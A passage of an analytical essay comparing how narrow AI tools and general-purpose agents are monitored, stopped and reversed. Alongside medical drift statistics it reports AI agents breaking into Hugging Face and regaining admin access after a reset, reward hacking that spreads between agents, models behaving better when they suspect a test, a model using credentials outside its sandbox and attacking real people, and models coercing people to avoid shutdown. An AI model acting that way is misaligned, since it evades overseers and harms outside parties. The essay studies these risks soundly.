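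People cut the agents off from Hugging Face within days, so the break-in was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. OpenAI has said that agents kept compromising its own systems after 13 July, but METR did not investigate that period.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

It is hard to tell from the July incident how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have brought together agents that were already trying to cheat, as well as leading others to start.

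Experiments can separate the two explanations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

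Agents running the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's previous work, which marked work "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model. The starting rate of 44% is so much higher than 7% largely because one sentence told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they had no teammate's work to copy.

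Cheating spread between agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents that see an accepted cheat may learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and they can still learn how from a rejected one.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

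Some of the results are more encouraging:

- When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.
- After a warning in a small team, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label. If the record had already accepted it, 82% did.
- When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.
- Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

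The result for Claude suggests that the behaviour is not inevitable, but this result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Nobody knows yet whether agents would also copy other kinds of rule-breaking.

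The gap between 7% and 94% is worrying for anyone testing general-purpose models, because a developer who tested this model only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team. Two AI tools that read mammograms in neighbouring hospitals may share a fault, but neither can learn a new fault from the other's results unless somebody retrains it on those results.

### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

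Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment environment that allowed it. Relevant features of the environment include how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. An AI tool that reads mammograms works in a critical setting but has almost no access or permissions.

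Experts disagree widely about how likely these conditions are. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Small disagreements about each condition can add up to a huge one overall. Suppose one expert gives the three conditions probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%, each assuming that the previous ones hold, and another gives 30%, 5% and 20%. (These figures are invented.)

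0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.3%

The first expert's total is 120 times the second's, although no single estimate differs by more than a factor of ten.

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents could not work on their own for long enough. These agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to obstacles, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

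The July break-in has made that reason out of date, because agents kept a complicated project going for days and found ways around many obstacles. It is weaker evidence of another ability on the report's list, continuing to operate when people try to shut a system down. Several agents noticed that their stolen logins had stopped working, and some waited. A system that could carry on after its overseers try to stop it remains hypothetical.

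Bengio and colleagues also concluded there was too little evidence to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a loss-of-control risk. That still seems right, because the July incident supports only the early stages of the extrapolation from agents that cheat on a test to a system that permanently escapes control.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage these dangers much as they manage those of other powerful technologies. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable but distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI system gets power from the access and authority people give it. They would therefore limit its power rather than rely on making its goals perfect.

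Engineers already have many ways to do this. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers to halt trading in a crash. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Narayanan and Kapoor trust such measures more than having a person approve every step, because busy staff tend to approve things without checking them.

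Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an organisation would hand real power to a system with a dangerous goal. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that a robot that broke traffic laws or stole when sent to buy paperclips would be withdrawn from use long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to help detect it.

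"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper compares it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that governance and alignment research are urgent. Wishful thinking may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong, and the events of July are a better test of its claims.

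Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, mostly from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but it harmed an outside company. Running agents with a route to the internet could count as deployment, but then a policy that waits for a product launch would start too late.

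The robot example also looks less convincing after July. It assumes that a dangerous system will reveal itself by misunderstanding what people want, but many of the OpenAI agents understood that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Vaid's results also show that a model can behave fairly well in a simple test and much worse among other agents, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

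In other ways, the incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents needed a shared software store, a route to the internet and logins that somebody had left exposed, and ordinary security work could have removed all three. Klonick (2026) is similarly sceptical in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, where she argues that the lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue.

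OpenAI had tried an ordinary fix just before the attack. According to METR, agents caused an outage in the software store on 4 July. OpenAI paused a number of tests, dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a clean copy of the store, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were messaging each other again. By 13 July they had regained administrator access.

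A faulty sepsis alert, like most normal technology, stays the same while a hospital works out how to fix it, but the OpenAI agents looked for another way through. Better engineers might have closed every gap, so this does not prove that normal safety methods must fail. However, a highly capable general system would presumably search better than these agents did, and nobody has shown that ordinary safeguards would hold against it.

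## How well can each kind of system be monitored after deployment?

A hospital can monitor a narrow AI tool by comparing its results with what later happens to patients. The method is sound, but a single mammography clinic could need about three years to notice a serious fall in accuracy, and many hospitals don't check their tools on their own patients. General-purpose models are harder to monitor because there is no single outcome to compare their outputs with. They may also behave differently when there are signs of a test, whereas a mammography tool gives the same image the same score whether or not it is being tested.

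### Checking inputs and outputs

Drift often shows first in a tool's inputs. A lender can compare this month's applicants with those in the data its model learned from, and a common way to do so is the population stability index. For each group of applicants, the lender multiplies the change in the group's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. Suppose that applicants under 30 have fallen from 40% of the total to 20%, and those over 50 have risen from 20% to 40%. The group in between has stayed at 40%, so it adds nothing:

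(0.2 − 0.4) × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.28

By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 calls for an investigation.

Checking a tool's inputs can't detect every kind of drift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the mix of people a tool assesses, from concept drift, a change in how their characteristics relate to what the tool predicts. In a recession, for example, loan applicants with the same incomes and repayment records as before may default more often. Their applications look normal, so a check on the inputs shows almost no change while the model's estimates get worse.

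A narrow tool's outputs are easy to count. Suppose a mammogram reader normally flags 5% of images, and new scanners push this up to 7%. A clinic could detect the change after about 820 examinations, without knowing which women have cancer. But a fall in sensitivity alone hardly changes the number of flags, because so few women have cancer. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, it flags 0.6 fewer women per 1,000, a change no clinic would notice in a total of about 50.

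Clinics can also keep a fixed set of old scans with known diagnoses and run them through the tool after every software update. This can catch a faulty update within a day, but it can't reveal a problem with new scanners or new patients.

### How many cancers a check requires

To detect a fall in sensitivity, the clinic has to wait for confirmed cancers and count how many the tool missed. It first has to decide how many mistaken alarms it will tolerate and how many real falls it can afford to overlook. A common choice is a 5% chance of an alarm if sensitivity is still 90%, and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has dropped to 80%. The number of confirmed cancers the clinic needs is then:

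[1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Among 69 cancers, the tool would miss about 7 if nothing had changed and about 14 if its sensitivity had fallen, so the clinic would raise the alarm at 11 or 12. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 11,500 examinations to collect 69. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

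| Change to detect | Confirmed cancers | Examinations | Time at 50 examinations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images flagged rises from 5% to 7% | None | 820 | Just over 3 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 69 | 11,500 | 11 months, plus the wait for missed cancers |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 253 | 42,000 | More than 3 years, plus the wait |

A clinic that waited two years for missed cancers to be discovered, as the Swedish researchers did, would need about three years to be reasonably sure that the share of cancers its tool caught had fallen from 90% to 80%. By then the tool would have missed about 22 cancers that it would once have caught, though radiologists might have found some of them.

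Clinics can detect a fault sooner by pooling their results, but only if the fault affects them all. If ten clinics of equal size pool their results and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one of them, the average falls only to 89%. Detecting that drop in the pooled results would take about 5,700 confirmed cancers, compared with 69 from the affected clinic alone.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A clinic that runs twelve independent checks a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but detect real falls in performance more slowly. It may be sensible to set two limits, a lower one at which staff look for a harmless explanation, such as an older group of patients, and a higher one at which they stop relying on the tool.

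### Alerts that change the outcome

For some tools, the outcomes are misleading even when they arrive quickly. In an invented example, a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat them all and prevent 15 of the cases. The records then show only 15 cases, so the alert appears to be right 15% of the time instead of 30%. It would look even less accurate if treatment prevented more cases. Retraining the tool on those records would also teach it to underestimate the risk to such patients.

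The error can also go the other way. For example, alerts from Epic's newer sepsis model may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. Nobody can tell from the records alone which effect is larger.

A hospital can avoid both problems by running a tool silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff. This is easy before launch, but once staff believe the alerts help patients, few hospitals will want to hide them to get cleaner data.

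### Incident reports designed for hardware

Regulators rely partly on reports of individual incidents. In the US, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The FDA collects the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The reporting system developed from one for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

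Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, an average of just over one per device. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. (The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own breakdown the four largest product types account for 82%.) These two products are not necessarily worse than the others, because MAUDE doesn't show how often people use each device, and their manufacturers may simply be more careful about reporting.

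The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which matters for AI because a tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another. 32% had no date and 30% left out the reporter's occupation, compared with 22% and 13% of reports about medical devices in general. Manufacturers often couldn't fill the gaps later, in one case because the user of a glucose monitor refused to help. Babic and colleagues found two reports classed as deaths, and neither gave any sign that the device was to blame.

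Better forms could fix the missing dates, but incident reports would still be a poor way to find many AI faults. A surgeon can see that a hip implant has broken, but a doctor who learns that an AI tool missed a cancer can't tell whether the tool has got worse, because even good mammogram readers miss some. The doctor would need to know the rate of missed cancers. Babic and colleagues point out that drift and poor performance in a particular group don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction, yet 91% of the reports are classed as malfunctions.

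A lack of reports is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the published safety notices of 18 European countries and found nothing about 826 of the 903 AI devices they studied, including 22 of the 43 that companies had recalled. The team calls for a unified surveillance system, which could produce error rates only if it also recorded how often hospitals use each device.

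Hospitals could do more of this monitoring themselves, but many don't. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have evaluated their models. Detecting drift requires continuous monitoring rather than a single evaluation, so presumably fewer hospitals would notice it.

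### No single outcome to track

People who oversee a general-purpose model can't just count missed cases, because they don't know in advance everything that could go wrong. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests new models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. People overseeing an agent may need to detect ordinary mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident.

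Agents produce far too much text for people to read, so developers commonly use one AI model to review the actions and written reasoning of another. Anthropic did this with its Claude models in 2026. A faulty set-up had given the models a live internet connection in some cybersecurity tests, although their instructions described a simulation without one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which staff discovered only in August.

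Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts are much harder to find than six cancers in 1,000 women. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would raise about 481,000 false alarms. Anthropic also knew what to look for, since every incident required internet access. The same search would probably have missed misbehaviour that left no such trace.

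It is also hard to know how much a monitor misses. AISI checked a monitor for cheating against examples that staff had found by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 such examples may do much worse on cheating that people find hard to spot, because the examples include only cheating that people found. Misbehaviour that a monitor misses may never come to light, whereas a tumour missed in cancer screening usually makes the patient ill eventually, and a registry can then count it.

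Some failures build up over many steps, so checking single outputs won't find them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a model with a memory can store something from one conversation and later treat it as established fact. A medical assistant might record a guess about a patient's allergy and rely on it weeks later, with each output looking reasonable. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend assessing whole interactions instead, which seems right, but they don't estimate how common such failures are.

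*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Models that suspect a test

A narrow tool behaves the same way in tests as in use unless someone designs it to do otherwise. A mammogram-reading tool's score depends on the image, so a scan will get the same score in a test as in a clinic. Volkswagen deliberately built engine software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, a fraud that became public in 2015. A general-purpose model, however, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

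AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

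The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed what the model did. The suspicion was correct, and the model might also voice it in ordinary work. If it did so as often in ordinary work as in tests, the tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the same article, cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much those choices changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because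 a tester would need both to correct a score.

A small outside experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to take an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line in the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

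The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the gap were similar in other tasks, an evaluation that the model recognised as a test would show only about a fifth of the real rate of cheating.

Awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised a web-search test and obtained the answers. In a more serious incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the AISI security test it was taking.

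In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so belief in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

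This uncertainty makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model isolated. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec. Training may have improved the model's behaviour, the model may have become better at recognising tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October over these two explanations for the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

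Testing a narrow tool on more cases gives a better estimate of how it will perform on similar patients. But if a model behaves differently in tests than in use, more testing only gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests. Even three million clean results would put no upper bound on its failure rate outside tests.

Monitoring a model during real work avoids part of the problem, but Kasneci and Kasneci warn that good behaviour under one form of oversight may not carry over to another. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says Claude should act consistently whether or not it suspects it is being tested. If a model reliably did so, tests would again be a good guide to its behaviour, but testers would need a way to confirm that it did.

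A highly capable general system would presumably be even better at telling tests from real work. If it hid an unintended goal, its monitoring record could look just like a safe system's.

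## Can a failure be stopped and its harm undone?

A clinic that finds a fault in its mammogram reader can switch the program off the same day, but a cancer the program missed a year ago has since had time to grow. Narrow tools are usually easy to stop, though less so if staff have lost the skill to work without them. A highly capable general system could also be hard to stop, and a single failure could be enough to cause irreversible harm.

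### Stopping, reversing and repairing

Reversibility has three levels. People may be able to stop the system, by switching it off or going back to an earlier version. They may also be able to reverse a decision, for example by releasing a blocked payment, or repair the harm the decision caused people.

A fault at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in June 2024 shows how different the levels can be, although it involved ordinary software, not AI. After an update, the exchange wrongly halted trading in about 40 stocks and displayed trades showing a 99% fall in the share price of Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company. Fortune (2024) reported that the disruption ended after about 45 minutes, when the price feed switched to a backup data centre running a different version of the software. The NYSE said it would cancel the bad Berkshire trades.

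By then, customers of the brokerage Interactive Brokers had seen the apparent crash and rushed to buy, and some of their orders went through at much higher prices (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). *Interactive Brokers Faces $48M Loss Following NYSE Trading Error* (Kirui, 2024) reports that the NYSE refused to cancel these trades and the broker covered its customers' losses. The broker lost $48 million, and the exchange denied its claims for compensation (The Star, *Interactive Brokers says it lost US$48mil due to NYSE glitch*, 2024). The exchange had its system working again within an hour and reversed the most absurd trades, but the broker still bore the loss from orders its customers had placed in the meantime.

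Narrow AI tools differ in the same way:

| Failure | Stop the system | Reverse the decision | Repair the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader misses a cancer | Minutes, if radiologists can take over | Minutes to reread the scan, once somebody suspects a mistake | Treatment can start, but the delay is permanent |
| Fraud filter blocks a genuine payment | Minutes, though thieves benefit | Minutes, once the customer confirms the payment | Usually complete |
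| Credit model refuses a good borrower | Quick, if the lender kept its old model | Easy in principle, but the lender rarely learns of the mistake | The house may have gone to another buyer |
| Trading program sends bad orders | Seconds with a working limit, but 45 minutes at Knight Capital | Exchanges cancel few trades | The firm and other traders keep most of their losses |

### Halts, cancelled trades and refunds

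Stock exchanges can stop trading quickly. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for US investors, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither fall triggers a halt after 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any hour.

Individual stocks have a faster safeguard. Each may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

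These halts respond to price moves regardless of whether an error caused them, so a faulty program could lose a great deal of money without triggering one. They can also miss a steady slide, because the average slides too. Suppose a stock with a 5% band drops evenly from $100 to $92 in five minutes. Its average over that time is $96, so the bottom of the band is $91.20 and trading continues.

A halt also leaves existing trades in place. To cancel one under the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, a US stock exchange, a trader must ask the exchange within 30 minutes of the trade. An official generally rules within another 30 minutes, and the losing side then has 30 minutes to appeal.

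Most requests to cancel trades would fail. During normal hours, IEX won't review a trade in a stock that has a price band unless something else went wrong, such as an exchange fault that let the trade through outside the band. When it reviews an event affecting 20 or more stocks, it cancels only trades at least 30% away from the reference price. Knight's orders moved most of the stocks it traded by less than 10%, so a rule like this would have left most of its trades in place.

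The rule is strict because the buyer in a mistaken trade may have already resold the shares, and cancelling the first sale would leave the buyer owing shares they no longer have. Cancelling later hurts more innocent people.

Bank customers have much more time. Under US rules for electronic payments, they can report an error up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that lists it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook (2021), a Federal Reserve publication. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. The bank can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime, as America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* explains.

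This temporary credit limits the harm before anyone knows who is right. However, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks that took longer than 10 days to investigate without giving the credit, or left out the interest. A customer who misses a rent payment while waiting may also have losses that the refund doesn't cover.

### Second readings, repeat tests and recalls

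Medicine has fewer ways to reverse a mistake, so it relies more on catching them before they have consequences. A second reading of a mammogram takes a radiologist a minute or two and can change the result before the patient hears it. The second reading works less well if both readers look at the same AI marks, because both may miss what the program missed.

Another scan may clear a patient within days or weeks of a false alarm, but a patient whose cancer was missed may wait two years for the next routine test, unless symptoms appear first.

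Some treatments are permanent, so an error has to be corrected before treatment. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer prevention, reports that software for finding polyps (growths in the bowel) increases the removal of harmless ones by about 11–39%. The patient usually recovers easily, but each removal carries some risk.

A recall corrects the product but doesn't necessarily reach the patients whom the product has already affected. Suppose a manufacturer announces that an update three months ago lowered the sensitivity of its mammogram-reading program from 90% to 80%. A clinic that examines 50 women a day would have used the faulty version on about 3,000 women. If 18 of them have cancer, the program would have missed about four cases instead of two. To find those women, radiologists would have to reread the roughly 2,850 scans that the program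 cleared, which would take 95 hours at two minutes per scan. They would probably find some of the missed cancers, up to three months late.

Real recalls can take far longer, and Lee and colleagues found some that were still unresolved after more than three years.

### When staff depend on the tool

Switching a tool off is a solution only if work can continue without it. Dependence on the tool can weaken that ability without anyone deciding to give it up. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies. Each satisfactory result makes people rely on the system a little more, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this. An organisation can then have a designated human supervisor even though nobody there is able to do the supervisor's job.

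The best-known evidence of this in medicine is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that could become cancerous. In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others.

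The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

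The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

If that is right, trials of such software may exaggerate its benefits. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were below the original rate of 28.4%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can apply this argument to earlier trials without checking whether the doctors in their control groups had been using AI.

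The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. One big change at the time was Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and Zhou thinks this omission could matter a lot.

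There are other reasons for caution. The centre with the highest detection rate had the largest fall, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the effect "skill reallocation", because a doctor who no longer has to search every frame may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They see a danger only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Three of the study's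 researchers replied to the letters that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

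Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would help a hospital that gives up a tool permanently, but it would help less if the tool failed suddenly, because the doctors would have to take over when their skills were weakest.

The Japanese results don't fit that explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Its doctors worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland, but their unaided detection rate did not decline. However, the doctors may have improved with practice over the three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. In a 2026 letter, *Reply to Henry and East*, the team said that studies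 of the question differ too much to support definite conclusions.

AI may have made the Polish doctors somewhat worse for a time, but probably by less than the full 6 points. The doctors in all three studies already knew how to do a colonoscopy. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns of "never-skilling", in which clinicians rely on AI before they have mastered the basics. Unlike doctors who are out of practice, these clinicians would have no earlier skills to recover.

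### Why a general system could be harder to reverse

The manufacturer of an AI mammogram reader knows which clinics use it and can tell each one to stop. Once a model is published or stolen, copies of it can be anywhere. *Keep The Future Human* warns that once a model is openly available, people can strip out most of its safety measures, and generally do. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

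Even willing users might not manage to delete every copy. Suppose 100 organisations hold copies of a dangerous model and each has a 99% chance of removing all of them. If their efforts are independent, the chance that every copy disappears is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

With 1,000 organisations it is less than 1 in 20,000.

The effects of a general system's actions could also spread further than its copies. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when a model can use tools, a small misunderstanding can lead it to alter data or permissions, or to start a process that nobody can reverse. Suppose a system had spent a month editing a hospital's patient records, rescheduling operations and signing contracts with suppliers. The hospital could restore the records from a backup made before that month, but it would lose every correct entry made since. It could not undo operations already performed, and the suppliers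 would still expect payment.

Dependence would also be a bigger problem with general AI. If a hospital loses an AI tool that reads mammograms, its radiologists have to read more scans for a while. If it lost a general system that read the scans, ordered the drugs and drew up the rota, people would have to take over all of that work on the same day. After ten years of relying on the system, many of the people who knew how to do the work might have retired without training anyone. Managers might then keep a faulty system running because turning it off would be more dangerous.

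All these obstacles would exist even if the system did nothing to prevent a shutdown. If it also resisted, as the argument for loss of control suggests it might, people could fail even to stop it, which is the simplest level of reversibility. Kasneci and Kasneci cite a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues in which models in controlled simulations used concealment or coercion to avoid being shut down or replaced. They add that such simulations don't show how often this would happen in real use.

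One possible safeguard is to prove mathematically that a person can always switch a system off. Keep The Future Human favours this approach but acknowledges that it works today only for fairly short programs and simple properties. Even a perfect off switch would not restore the hospital's altered records or missing staff.

### Small risks that add up

People can recover from a reversible failure and carry on. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance each year of a failure that stops work for a week and does no lasting harm. Over 50 years, it will almost certainly fail at least once. On average, it will fail five times and stop work for five weeks in total.

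With an irreversible failure, the question is whether it ever happens. If the chance is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A yearly risk of 0.1% accumulates to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, over 50 years.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
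| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

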